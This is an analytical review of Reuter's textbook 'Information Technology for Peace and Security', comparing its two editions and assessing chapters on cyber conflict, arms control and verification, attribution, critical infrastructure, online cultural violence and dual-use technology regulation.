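# Christian Reuter's textbook "Information Technology for Peace and Security"

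## The book, its two editions and what they cover

*Information Technology for Peace and Security* is an English-language textbook about the role of computing in war, in conflicts short of war and in keeping the peace. Its editor, Christian Reuter, is professor of computer science at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, where he holds the chair of Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC). Reuter has doctorates in information systems and security policy, roughly the two fields that the book combines. According to his slides for a November 2024 lecture, *Cyber War und Cyber Peace* (Reuter, 2024), the PEASEC team has more than 30 people and works at the overlap of cyber security, peace and conflict research, and human–computer interaction.

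In the preface to *Information Technology for Peace and Security* (2019), Reuter explained that few textbooks combined computer science with peace and security research, and that his new group in Darmstadt felt a mission to fill the gap. A year later, in *Towards IT Peace Research* (2020), he still described research at the intersection of the two disciplines as not well established. His early announcement of the book named students of computer science, information systems, peace and conflict studies and political science as its readers, and also offered it as a handbook for scientists, IT developers and political advisers. Nearly every chapter ends with exercises.

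### Basic concepts

Much of the book's vocabulary comes from peace and conflict studies and may be new to computer scientists. *Negative peace* is the absence of direct violence. *Positive peace* also requires the absence of structural and cultural violence. Structural violence is harm caused by social arrangements rather than direct attacks. Cultural violence consists of ideas, symbols or messages that make other violence seem acceptable. The book's scope depends on which definition of peace it uses. Positive peace brings in propaganda and hate speech, whereas a book limited to negative peace could have stopped at cyber attacks and weapons.

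*Outlook* (Reuter, Aal and colleagues, 2024) summarises the physicist Jürgen Altmann's argument in chapter 3 that states keep armed forces because no world authority guarantees their safety. Because those forces can attack as well as defend, this produces the *security dilemma*, in which one state arms to feel safer, others feel threatened and arm too, and all end up less secure. Altmann's solution is *arms control*, meaning agreements between states that limit the development, possession or use of weapons. States that accept limits need *verification* to check that the others keep to the agreement. According to *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024), this means observing, counting or monitoring specific actions. *Confidence and security building measures* (CSBMs) are less demanding. They are exchanges of information, visits and consultations that make armed forces more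 predictable to each other, and they can come before any limit on weapons. Software is much harder for inspectors to count than tanks, a problem discussed in the chapters on cyber peace and arms control.

### From the first edition to the second

Springer Vieweg published the first edition in March 2019, as an e-book on the 12th and a paperback on the 25th. It had 424 pages and 19 chapters, written by 27 authors from 12 universities and institutes. The second edition (Reuter, 2024) followed on 1 November 2024, with 532 pages and 22 chapters. Its 31 authors came from 14 institutions, according to PEASEC's announcement (2024).

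| 2019: seven parts | 2024: eight parts | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| I Introduction and Fundamentals (ch. 1–3) | I Introduction and Fundamentals (1–3) | New title for ch. 2, "Peace Informatics" |
| II Cyber Conflicts and War (4–6) | II Cyber Conflicts and War (4–6) | "Darknets as Tools for Cyber Warfare" became "Darknets and Civil Security" |
| III Cyber Peace (7–9) | III Cyber Peace (7–9) | New title for the dual-use chapter |
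| IV Cyber Arms Control (10–12) | IV Cyber Arms Control (10–12) | Unmanned systems out, attribution in |
| V Cyber Attribution and Infrastructures (13–15) | V Cyber Infrastructures (13–15) | Attribution out; new chapter on secure critical infrastructures |
| – | VI Artificial Intelligence (16–17) | New chapter on AI and cyber weapons; unmanned systems came from Part IV |
| VI Culture and Interaction (16–18) | VII ICT in Peace and Conflict (18–20) | Safety and security out; new chapter on digital peacebuilding |
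| VII Outlook (19) | VIII Outlook (21–22) | New chapter on teaching |

The second edition drops only one chapter, *Safety and Security* (Nordmann and Ripper, 2019), which contained the book's longest discussion of what engineers are responsible for. Nordmann and Ripper gave a historical and philosophical account of how safety and security relate, and suggested that engineers might be the new "guardians of peace" as technology absorbs more and more of politics. The second edition covers the topic only in a section of the resilience chapter and another among the definitions in chapter 2. The darknets chapter still explains securitisation, the process by which people turn an issue into a matter of security.

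Moving attribution (finding out who carried out a cyber attack) makes sense, since a treaty on cyber weapons would be of little use if nobody could establish who had broken it. The case for moving unmanned systems is weaker, because the chapter's title still ends in "a Challenge for Arms Control". It is now one of two chapters in the AI part, both about weapons. In the new chapter 21, *Teaching Peace Informatics*, Reuter, Riebe and colleagues (2024) describe the Darmstadt course that shares the book's name.

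Reuter and his co-authors renamed the field when they retitled chapter 2 for the 2024 edition. They had called it "IT peace research" in 2019 and now call it *peace informatics*, meaning research and teaching that combine computer science with peace and conflict studies. In the chapter, they discuss definitions of peace, conflict, war and their cyber variants at length because they think states can hardly agree on rules for military and intelligence uses of IT until they agree on what the words mean. An appendix surveys the German research landscape.

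The German cybersecurity centre ATHENE, through which some of the public funding came, announced in *New Edition* (2024) that Reuter's team had thoroughly revised the book, with attention to Russia's war against Ukraine and the conflict between Israel and Hamas. That description is fair for Ukraine. Franken and Reuter (2024), in *Secure Critical Infrastructures*, cite the hack of the satellite operator Viasat, which disrupted around 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, and the blockade of Ukrainian ports, which contributed to famines elsewhere. Kaufhold, Haunschild and Reuter (2024), in *Cultural Violence and Peace Interventions in Social Media*, draw several examples of fake news from the same war. That chapter covers Gaza far less, mainly in a caption about people passing off footage from the video game Arma 3 as fighting in Ukraine and Gaza.

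The second edition leaves some passages unrevised. In the outlook chapter, Reuter and colleagues still write of misinformation around the 2016 US presidential election and "Facebook's current reaction to this". By November 2024 that reaction was eight years old, and the sentence is almost certainly left over from the first edition. The outdated wording matters a little more in this chapter than it would elsewhere, because the chapter is meant to look 5 to 15 years ahead.

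### Infrastructures

*Critical infrastructure* means systems such as the power grid or the water supply whose failure would seriously harm a society. Franken and Reuter compare six official definitions and find that some are based on the service a system provides and others on the damage its failure would cause. They also report the criticism that state-centred definitions tend to miss cross-border infrastructure such as submarine data cables and satellites. Germany recognises ten sectors. Energy, IT and telecommunications, transport, water and (since 2021) municipal waste count as technical infrastructures; finance, health, food, state and administration, and media and culture count as socio-economic ones.

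The sectors depend on each other, which makes the analysis difficult. Franken and Reuter adopt a scheme that Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly published in 2001. A dependency can be physical, as when water pumps need electricity, or cyber, when one system needs data from another. It is geographic when a local event can hit several systems because they are close together, and logical when systems are linked in some other way, often through human decisions. Failures spread along these links. A power cut that stops the pumps and dries up the taps is a cascading failure. In an escalating failure, one disruption makes another worse and delays the repairs. If a landslide cuts a road, a telephone line and a power line in the same valley, the failures have a common cause.

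The clearest case is Tonga, where a volcanic eruption in 2022 severed the only submarine cable and the whole country lost its internet connection for a week. Financial transactions also failed for several days, although the banks were undamaged.

*Criticality* is a measure of how important an infrastructure is, judged by how its failure would affect the supply of goods and services. It is relative, meaning that one system is more or less critical than another. Some researchers use the concept to look for weak points, while others use it to ask how well an infrastructure can keep a society going during an emergency. A more sceptical group studies how people come to label something critical. Franken and Reuter give this group some support, observing that people accept additions to the list of critical systems much more readily than removals.

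Chapter 15 may be an example of this drift. In it, Tobias Dehling, Sebastian Lins and Ali Sunyaev discuss critical *information* infrastructures, which are information systems whose disruption would damage vital functions of society. Their four examples include the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse, though no vital function seems to have depended on Tay. They argue more convincingly that an IT system can become critical so gradually that its operator never notices or installs the protection it now needs. Operators are also moving their systems to cloud providers, which saves money but makes many of them dependent on the same few services.

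*Resilience* is the ability to keep core functions running through a disaster or an attack. In chapter 14, Matthias Hollick and Stefan Katzenbeisser recommend "defence in depth", or several layers of security controls. They also want designers to divide systems into fairly independent parts that keep working during an attack. According to the outlook chapter, this is difficult because extra layers cost money, old devices and protocols stay in use, and working systems are hard to divide into independent parts. Hollick and Katzenbeisser say more basic research is needed before engineers can turn the principle into standard designs.

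According to the *vulnerability paradox*, the less often a country's services fail, the more harm a failure does, because people stop preparing for one. For example, few households keep a generator where the power rarely goes out. Franken and Reuter take the idea from the German government's 2009 strategy and use it to argue for a "risk culture" in which the state, companies and citizens talk openly about possible failures. The mechanism is plausible, but they support it with an illustration rather than data, so they don't show how large the effect is.

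They are more concrete about who is responsible. Private companies run about 80 percent of Germany's critical infrastructure, and a company that must make a profit will not pay for protection against rare disasters unless the law requires it. Two EU directives from 2022 require it, one mainly for physical protection and one for cyber security. But many of the subcontractors who repair local fibre-optic cables are too small to be covered by the German rules.

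### Social media, activism and peacebuilding

No chapter is titled "crisis informatics", although it is one of PEASEC's fields and Reuter wrote his doctoral thesis on technology for crisis management. In Chapter 18, Kaufhold and colleagues quote Soden and Palen's one-line definition of it as a "multidisciplinary field combining computing and social science knowledge of disasters". The chapter also includes the field's methods, mostly as tools for monitoring social media, but its framework is cultural violence. Haunschild, Kaufhold and Reuter had already covered cultural violence in a 2022 chapter, and in the textbook they work through three cases: fake news, cyber abuse and terrorist recruitment.

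Fake news comes in three types. Fabricated content is entirely invented, such as the video-game footage that people passed off as war. Manipulated content is real material that someone has altered. During the invasion of Ukraine, for example, somebody altered a video so that the Ukrainian president appeared to ask his citizens to surrender. Misinterpreted content is genuine material in a false context. Pro-Russian propagandists presented a clip of Uzbek soldiers dancing at a concert in Tashkent as Russian soldiers looking forward to the war.

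The chapter's most serious example is Myanmar. The military there set up social media accounts disguised as entertainment, which had 1.3 million followers, and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. It also sent rumours to both Muslims and Buddhists that the other group was about to attack, so that both would look to the army for protection. This is cultural violence as the book defines it, because the messages prepared people to accept killing.

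Kaufhold and colleagues list five countermeasures: gatekeeping by platforms or fact-checkers, moderation by the crowd, media literacy, law, and detection by algorithm. They don't say which is best, and the studies they cite give reasons for caution about most of them. On X, formerly Twitter, users can attach a correcting note to a post, and the note stays if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. One study found that party loyalty strongly influences which posts users challenge. Another found both crowds and machine learning less accurate than professional fact-checkers. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to delete illegal content quickly. Critics said platforms would also delete lawful posts to be safe, which would feed conspiracy theories.

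**Cyber abuse** covers cyberbullying, which mostly targets individuals, and hate speech, which targets groups. In a regular survey by the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, the share of German internet users who frequently encountered hate speech rose from 27 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2021. Only 28 percent of those who had noticed hate comments had ever reported one. Countermeasures include networking centres, which point victims to help, and reporting centres, which counsel victims, pass comments to the authorities and ask platforms to delete them. Such services can receive more cases than they can handle. The volunteers behind Hassmelden, one of the first central reporting offices in Germany, gave up in 2022 for this reason. Software can help sort the material, but algorithms trained on carelessly labelled examples reproduce social prejudice, and algorithms become less accurate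 as the language of hate changes.

**Terrorist recruitment** is the most dated of the three cases, because most of its research concerns the Islamic State in the mid-2010s. A newer finding also challenges its premise. Hamid and Ariza reported in 2022 that most terrorists join offline, and that offline recruits are more likely to attack and kill more people when they do. The countermeasures are factual clarification, counter-narratives, parody and satire, and hacking. In a 2017 study of Twitter led by Reuter, satire drew the most attention, while hacking achieved little because the owners of blocked accounts opened new ones. Attention is a weak measure of effectiveness, though, because a joke about the Islamic State can spread widely among people who would never have joined it.

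Social bots are programs that post automatically and imitate people. Their operators use them to fake grassroots movements (*astroturfing*) and to drown out topics. Syrian bots, for example, flooded the hashtag "#Syria" so that readers could no longer find tweets supporting the revolution.

Kaufhold and colleagues end by sorting the interventions they discuss into a grid, as human or machine and as malicious or positive. They class hacking and censorship-prone laws as positive, which some readers will dispute. They seem to know this, since they present their idea of "good" in a footnote as their own moral conviction, and in an exercise they ask students whether the countermeasures can themselves exert cultural violence. In the outlook, Reuter and colleagues say that how much the measures contribute to peace still needs systematic research.

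Chapter 19 is about people who use social media during conflicts. Konstantin Aal and five co-authors present case studies of activists in Ukraine, Palestine and Syria, in Republika Srpska (the Serb-led part of Bosnia and Herzegovina) and around the FARC-EP, the Colombian guerrilla movement. They look closely at how people adapt ordinary tools to their circumstances, which may include surveillance, the risk that police will arrest them or their families, and unreliable internet access. They find that online and offline life are hard to separate under such conditions.

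The authors write that the early hopes of the Arab Spring have faded. States control the networks and have more money, and the authors expect the imbalance to shift further in the states' favour, even as activists and groups such as Amnesty International get better at protecting themselves. They also criticise researchers in their own field for treating platforms only as places where others act, when the companies' design decisions shape what activists can do.

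Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame wrote the new chapter 20, on *digital peacebuilding*, the use of digital technology to prevent violence and mend relations between groups. She sorts the work by three aims. Work on human security includes conflict analysis, crisis mapping and early warning of violence. Work on social cohesion includes media literacy, online dialogue and digital forms of democracy. Work on social justice includes documenting abuses with phones, telling personal stories and organising movements. Her chapter comes closest to positive peace because she asks what people could build, whereas Kaufhold and colleagues mostly ask how to stop harmful messages.

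Schirch warns that many people lack access to the tools, that the tools put privacy at risk, and that authoritarian governments misuse them. She argues for "peace engineering", in which engineers make promoting peace a design goal from the start. Money is a more immediate problem, and she points to the Council on Technology and Social Cohesion, which campaigns for public policy and funding to make such projects affordable.

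## Cyber war, arms control and verification

*Information Technology for Peace and Security* describes cyber conflict as continuing in peacetime. In the 2019 edition, Ingo Ruhmann and Ute Bernhardt use *information warfare* for any means, technical or not, of disrupting an adversary's ability to pursue its goals, including propaganda, hacking and the bombing of a headquarters. They trace the idea through military doctrine. A 1996 US Army field manual required commanders to seek "information dominance" in peace as well as in war. Russian strategists reserved attacks on technical systems for wartime but regarded psychological influence as permanent. China's army at first focused mainly on wars between states, but later made cyber operations a peacetime task too.

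Doctrine is better evidence of what armies intend than of what they achieve. Ruhmann and Bernhardt also misread it at least once. They say that US doctrine explicitly orders lethal force against media representatives, but the passage they quote, from a 2012 manual, is about changing the decisions of "adversary and enemy decisionmakers" and doesn't mention journalists.

In chapter 5, Dominik Herrmann deals with espionage, which international law does not treat as a use of force. He counts an operation as espionage if it only collects information, and as a possible attack if it does more. But both usually start with the same kind of break-in, so a government that finds an intruder in its power grid can't easily tell which it is facing.

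In the outlook chapter, Reuter and colleagues summarise Herrmann's view that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all governments closed their hacking programmes. But a government that secretly kept its own would gain an advantage over the others, and cheating is easy, so nobody stops. Governments also stockpile *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about and so can't fix. This leaves everyone who uses the product exposed, including the government's own citizens. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks spread around the world with the help of tools stolen from the US National Security Agency.

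### Stuxnet and the militarisation of cyberspace

*From Cyber War to Cyber Peace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) describes how armed forces have moved into cyberspace. NATO declared in 2014 that a cyber attack could trigger its collective defence clause, and in 2016 it recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations. Germany created a cyber command in April 2017, with about 16,000 personnel. Two chapters report different figures for states' offensive capabilities from the same 2013 survey by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Ruhmann and Bernhardt give 41 states with offensive units, while Reinhold and Reuter give 47 with military cyber programmes, only ten of them nominally offensive.

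Reinhold and Reuter's main example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in June 2010 on control computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it had been sabotaging centrifuges for several years. The plant had no connection to the internet, and the software got in on an infected USB drive. The attack took so much money, skill and knowledge of the plant that analysts suspected a government. Based on press reports, Reinhold and Reuter treat it as confirmed that US and Israeli services built Stuxnet together.

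Reinhold and Reuter quote Sommer and Brown's definition of a weapon, which requires that its user can control its release, can roughly forecast its effects and will not harm friends or bystanders. It is unclear whether Stuxnet qualifies, because it destroyed its intended target but inactive copies turned up on tens of thousands of other systems. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide by experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre, reserves the term "armed attack" for cyber activities that cause death, injury or significant destruction. Reinhold and Reuter find this criterion insufficient, because malware can do its damage slowly and indirectly, or in a country that nobody meant to attack.

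Stuxnet is also unusual because, according to the authors, states have in most cases used cyber weapons to gain hidden access, which is closer to spying than to bombing. They expect that an all-destructive cyber war will probably never happen and that armies will use cyber weapons alongside conventional ones. Russia's war against Ukraine fits that forecast well. The forecast is harder to reconcile with a campaign by the German Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Societal Responsibility (FIfF), which the chapter covers at length. FIfF wants states to outlaw cyber weapons because it considers them in many ways as dangerous and inhumane as biological and chemical ones. The chapter's list of incidents, most of them data thefts, offers little support for that comparison.

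### Attribution

A state that wants to strike back in self-defence has to find out quickly who attacked it. Attackers make this hard by working through hijacked computers in other countries and by planting false clues. Saalbach (2019), in *Attribution of Cyber Attacks*, divides the task into two steps. Investigators first assign an attack to a particular attacker or group, then try to uncover who that is in the real world. He sees significant recent progress in the first step. An analyst may show that one group carried out ten break-ins without knowing who its members are or which government, if any, pays them.

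Clues to an attacker's identity include reused encryption keys, the servers used to control the malware, traces of a particular language and coding habits. Long operations leave more clues. In 2013 the US company Mandiant traced years of attacks on American organisations to a unit of the Chinese army. According to Saalbach, investigators now rely less on analysing malware after an attack and more on active intelligence work, both cyber and conventional, with some help from AI in combining the data. He still expects attackers to stay one step ahead. Spáčil (2025), in *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, also finds that the technical possibilities for attribution have increased significantly, thanks to better technology and the sharing of information about attackers.

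The book is inconsistent about whether the source of a cyber attack can be identified. Reinhold and Reuter describe the Mandiant case, yet in summarising FIfF's demands they write that the source "cannot be identified", which is too strong. Still, better forensics help mainly with the technical aspect of attribution, which UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023) separates from the legal and political aspects. Governments seldom publish their evidence when they accuse another state, and they may have political reasons for the accusation. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of the US decision to sanction North Koreans over the hacking of a Sony company, for which they think the evidence was insufficient.

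### Why the old treaties transfer badly

Inspectors under the older treaties look for physical objects. In their verification chapter, Reinhold and Reuter reduce the established checks to four: where an item is, how many there are, whether a measurable property stays below a limit, and who sells it to whom. Nuclear inspectors seal machinery, install cameras and take samples. Chemical weapons inspectors can use similar methods, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

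Most of these checks fail for software. Anyone can copy it perfectly in seconds, so an inspector who watches a state delete a cyber weapon cannot tell how many copies remain. A state can also hide the weapon in an encrypted part of a disk that looks like empty space. Finding an attack tool proves little, since security companies use the same tools to test their clients' networks. FIfF's demand for complete disarmament runs into this problem because it exempts hacking tools for defence.

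Secrecy is a further obstacle. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, call a cyber weapon that uses a zero-day flaw a "one-shot weapon", because its release reveals the flaw and the victims can then repair it. Declaring such a weapon in any useful detail would also reveal the flaw and make the weapon useless, whereas a state can declare its nerve gas and still have it. This makes declarations much harder to negotiate than they were for chemical weapons.

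Governments also disagree about what they would be regulating. The United States and European states use "cyberspace" to mean computers and networks, while Russia and China include the information on them, which could allow censorship. There is also no agreed way to classify cyber weapons. Definitions based on the damage done can only be applied after an attack, which is too late for a treaty meant to prevent one. Reinhold and Reuter have therefore proposed judging software by technical features that experts can measure beforehand.

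Burgers and Robinson (2018), in *Keep Dreaming*, argue that cyber arms control is not a viable policy option. Reinhold and Reuter's best reply is that arms control usually began with small steps, such as the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and grew stricter later. But the stricter nuclear treaties depended on missiles and launchers that inspectors could count, which weakens the precedent. The ban on biological weapons may be a closer precedent. It has been in force since 1975 without a verification system, and an attempt to add inspections failed in 2001.

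The first attempt to apply arms control to software used export controls. Members of the *Wassenaar Arrangement*, now 42 states, coordinate their controls on exports of conventional arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to their control list, roughly meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or change how it runs. Each member applies the list through its own laws and makes its own decisions, so the controls are uneven. They also cover only exports, so they don't limit the cyber weapons a member can build for its own forces.

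### Altmann's first step

Because limits are so difficult, Jürgen Altmann would start with confidence and security building measures (CSBMs). The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, has a detailed set for land and air forces, the Vienna Document of 2011. It is not a treaty, but it is politically binding, so states must follow it. The OSCE also has measures for cyberspace, but these are voluntary and do not cover armed forces. In *CSBMs for Cyber Forces?*, Altmann (2021) went through the Vienna Document chapter by chapter to see what could apply to cyber forces.

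| Vienna Document measure | Altmann's view of a cyber version |
|---|---|
| Data on organisation and personnel | Feasible |
| Exchange of doctrine, planning and budgets | Feasible; the voluntary OSCE measures include part of it |
| Consultation about unusual activities; voluntary visits to dispel concerns | Feasible; the OSCE measures include part of it |
| Data on weapons | Very intrusive |
| Observation of military activities; inspections | Very intrusive |
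| Advance notice of military activities | Very intrusive and hard to define |
| Deployment plans, annual calendars, limits on large activities | Hard to define or carry out |

The feasible measures would reveal a cyber force's size and purpose to other states, but not which systems it can break into. That information would still be useful if the danger is miscalculation. Altmann worries especially about automated responses, which leave little time to find out whether an attack came from the apparent culprit. A staff list and a hotline might help in such cases, but they would do little against a government that intends to deceive.

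Past agreements give some support to both views. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a joint dialogue and on hotlines, which may keep cyber incidents from escalating but don't prevent hacking. *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace* lists later American allegations that Chinese state hackers targeted vaccine research in 2020 and tampered with routers in 2023. China denied the router allegations.

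### What inspectors could measure

In the verification chapter, Reinhold and Reuter look for checks that would eventually support limits on arms. They point out that, unlike the sea or the air, cyberspace is entirely human-made, so people could redesign it to be easier to monitor. For now they consider only measurements that outsiders could take without altering the inspected computers. Of the four older principles, they think a limit on some measurable quantity transfers best to cyberspace.

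The least intrusive option is to measure the size of a facility by its power supply, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and technical staff. Operators already log much of this. Inspectors would compare the figures over time, and a sudden jump would suggest a new capability. In 2013, Mandiant cited similar evidence, the expansion of network capacity in Shanghai (the chapter wrongly has Beijing), to support its case against the Chinese army. But inspectors can't tell from electricity consumption what the computers are doing. Hardware also improves, so a facility with a fixed limit of 10 kilowatts could do far more computing after several years.

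Inspectors could look for the use of cyber weapons by recording the *metadata* of network traffic, meaning the sender's and recipient's addresses, the amount of data and the time. Reinhold and Reuter compare it to the label and date stamp on an envelope. Metadata could show that a military network had been in contact with a power company's computers just before they failed. If the attackers went through a hijacked computer in a third country, however, the record would show only the first leg of the route. Inspectors could also examine the content of the traffic with deep packet inspection, but they might then see state secrets and private messages. To protect individuals, Reinhold and Reuter suggest storing addresses only at the level of whole networks, which would also make the evidence less precise.

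Anonymisation services such as Tor hide the origin of a connection by passing it through a chain of servers. Inspectors can often detect that somebody on a monitored network is using Tor by recognising its entry servers or patterns in the traffic, but they can't see where the connection ends. A treaty could forbid a cyber unit to use such services, but its members could evade the ban simply by working from somewhere else.

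Another check compares traffic with public databases of known software flaws, since an attempt to exploit a flaw often leaves a recognisable pattern. Zero-day attacks are not in the databases, and attackers can disguise the others. Reinhold and Reuter answer that inspectors could store the traffic records and search them again once a flaw becomes public. They cite a RAND study that put the average life of a zero-day exploit at 6.9 years, so inspectors might not discover a violation until long after the government responsible had left office. They also argue that most malicious activity uses well-known flaws. That is true of cyber attacks in general, but treaty inspectors would have to detect violations by the best-equipped armed forces, which are the most likely to have exploits for flaws that are not yet public.

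Verifying compliance by monitoring network traffic depends on trustworthy records. Reinhold and Reuter propose a blockchain, in which a cryptographic signature ties each entry to the ones before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every later one. This protects existing records but requires considerable computing and storage. It can't show that a government sent all its traffic past the monitor, and Reinhold and Reuter leave the question of how to prevent circumvention to future research. This gap is large, since a network monitor would not have detected the USB drive that carried Stuxnet into the plant.

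Altmann thinks states would find occasional inspections of their cyber forces very intrusive, and a permanent log of those forces' traffic would be more intrusive still. States would be more likely to accept measurements of power, cooling and staff, but these show much less.

### The talks since 2018

The arms control chapter is only partly up to date. Its history of older treaties runs to 2023, when Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The section on cyberspace stops in 2018. It describes the rival proposals that Russia and the United States put to the UN that October, but not their outcome.

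Reinhold and Reuter describe the UN expert group of 2015 as the last successful one. That group recommended voluntary norms under which states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, attack each other's computer emergency teams or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The next group failed in 2017 because its members could not agree how international law applies to a state's response to an attack. Their description was out of date well before the second edition appeared, because in 2021 both a new expert group and a working group open to all UN members reached consensus.

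A second working group followed. In July 2022 it adopted by consensus a progress report that asked states for concrete proposals on confidence building, as the CyberPeace Institute notes. In its final report, adopted by consensus in July 2025, states agreed to replace the group with a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. The agreement is a gain for diplomacy because governments no longer have to negotiate a new mandate every few years, but it does not make the norms binding.

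Less has changed at the OSCE. According to its *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, all participating states have made a political commitment to follow 16 confidence-building measures, adopted in 2013 and 2016. These include naming contact points and sharing information about vulnerabilities. In *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, Pleil (2025) found that governments actively apply some such measures, while others are still at an early stage. She also argues that the talks themselves build trust, even when they produce few measurable results. That supports Altmann's choice of starting point, but the binding measures he proposes for cyber forces have not been adopted.

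Neither the UN nor the OSCE process has produced a binding limit on cyber weapons or a scheme for verifying one. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, judges that international law and voluntary norms have not effectively prevented harmful behaviour in cyberspace. It recommends that the EU and its partners focus on making attacks more expensive through resilience, better forensics and joint investigations.

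## Dual-use technology, AI and autonomous weapons

Arms control deals with weapons that states already have or plan to build, but much of the technology in them comes from research not intended for weapons. In *Dual-Use Information Technology*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2024) ask what researchers and governments can do at the research stage. Darmstadt's computer science students raised the question long before the textbook did, with a baby holding an assault rifle as their mascot since 1986.

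### Three definitions and an objection

The oldest definition counts a technology as dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. It suits nuclear technology, which only states could afford. Life scientists worry more about terrorists and laboratory accidents, so they ask whether someone could easily misuse beneficial research to do harm. The philosopher John Forge proposed a third definition in 2010. He counts an item as dual-use if its main purpose is not weaponry and there is either a high enough risk that people will use it to design or make a weapon, or a great enough threat that they will use it in an improvised one.

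Some technologies are dual-use under one of these definitions but not another. Payroll software is dual-use in the first sense because an army can use it, but it harms nobody and is not part of a weapon. Spyware that the police use against journalists does harm without any military use, and it meets Forge's definition only if spyware counts as a weapon. A delivery drone meets all three definitions. Riebe and colleagues ultimately count a technology as dual-use if it meets any of the three, which covers nearly all of computing.

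That leaves them open to an objection by Herbert Lin, which they report but don't really answer. Lin argued in 2016 that IT doesn't belong in the same class as physics, biology and chemistry, because it is general-purpose and information isn't directly harmful. US law gives him some support, since its definition of weapons of mass destruction covers poisons, disease organisms and radiation but not cyber weapons, even though sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people. Lin seems right about computing as a whole, since no government could sensibly license every database. He is less convincing about particular products such as spyware, which are what governments have tried to control.

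### Encryption, spyware and AI

Governments' options range from training researchers to passing binding laws. Softer measures suit early research, when the outcome is still unknown, while export controls apply to finished products.

Encryption was the first kind of IT to come under such controls. After the Second World War, it was used mainly by armed forces, and the United States restricted trade in it. The web then created civilian demand, which left export controls little chance of holding. From 1992 the US government repeatedly loosened them and exempted mass-market products. It also proposed *key escrow*, in which somebody keeps a copy of each key so that law enforcement can decrypt messages. Developers and civil rights activists fought this proposal in the "crypto wars" of the 1990s and deliberately undermined the trade restrictions. They largely won, and popular messaging apps now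 encrypt messages all the way from sender to recipient.

Spyware has far fewer ordinary buyers, so controls on it ought to work better. The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on "intrusion software" covers the systems used to produce, operate, deliver or communicate with such software. Security companies complained that the vague wording could also cover tools they need for research. The members made exceptions for some tools, such as debuggers, which programmers use to find errors. The EU has required individual export licences since 2015, and its member states must refuse one if there is a clear risk of internal repression.

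EU member states don't all apply the export rules for dual-use goods in the same way. According to Riebe and colleagues, the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had not approved the export. Their account omits the EU's revised dual-use regulation of 2021, which extended controls to some surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list.

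The chapter identifies no Wassenaar controls on AI and turns to EU rules instead. The EU's 2019 guidelines call for lawful, ethical and robust AI, but they aren't binding. The AI Act is binding, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's global turnover. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, negotiators reached a deal in 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, three months before the second edition appeared. The chapter, however, presents it as a legal proposal from 2023. The Act requires model evaluations and adversarial testing from companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, but the chapter lists these among the duties for "high-risk" systems.

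A more serious omission is that the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells navigation software to both farmers and an army has to comply, but a company that builds it only for an army doesn't. Riebe and colleagues expect the EU's rules to influence companies worldwide and to serve as a blueprint for other governments. That may be true for civilian AI, but other governments can't use the Act as a model for regulating weapons.

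Riebe, Schmid and Reuter published a newer version of the chapter in 2026. In *Creative Uses of IT*, they name all seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. They also replace a remark about "so-called killer robots" with the statement that weapons with autonomous functions are on the rise. But they still mistakenly call the AI Act a 2023 proposal, probably because they last consulted their web sources in June 2024.

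### Technology assessment

Researchers who want to prevent misuse face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, change has become expensive and slow. *Technology assessment* is an attempt to study a technology's effects on society while it is still easy to change.

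Technology assessment takes several forms. Experts write reports, and some parliaments employ specialists to advise their members. The German Bundestag has had such an office since 1990 (the chapter says 1973), and the US Congress had one from 1972 until it cut the funding in 1995. Participatory assessment involves the social groups that a technology may affect. In prospective assessment, researchers look for harmful effects while they are still designing the technology, so this form is the most useful for computer scientists with their own projects.

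All this rests on the precautionary principle. Riebe and colleagues take their version from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people facing an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario should let the pessimistic one guide them. He was thinking of irreversible damage to nature and future generations. The rule is hard to apply to software because almost any program has a pessimistic scenario, so following it literally would mean abandoning most of computer science. Riebe and colleagues don't say how likely or how bad a scenario must be before it counts, and Forge doesn't say what makes a risk "sufficiently high".

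The textbook's advice on design is more practical. In *value sensitive design*, developers find out which values matter to the people concerned, look for conflicts between them and try to resolve them in the product. The textbook also adapts a scheme by Gogoll and colleagues that divides decisions among three levels. Lawmakers decide which technologies society wants, managers decide what to sell, and developers choose the model or the data. Developers have the least say over whether a product exists, though they can warn the other two groups.

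Many software teams now work in short cycles of building and testing. This gives them repeated chances to check for misuse, but constant changes also make safety requirements harder to fulfil and measure. The textbook raises both points but does not say which matters more.

### The Civil Clause, applied to a rescue drone

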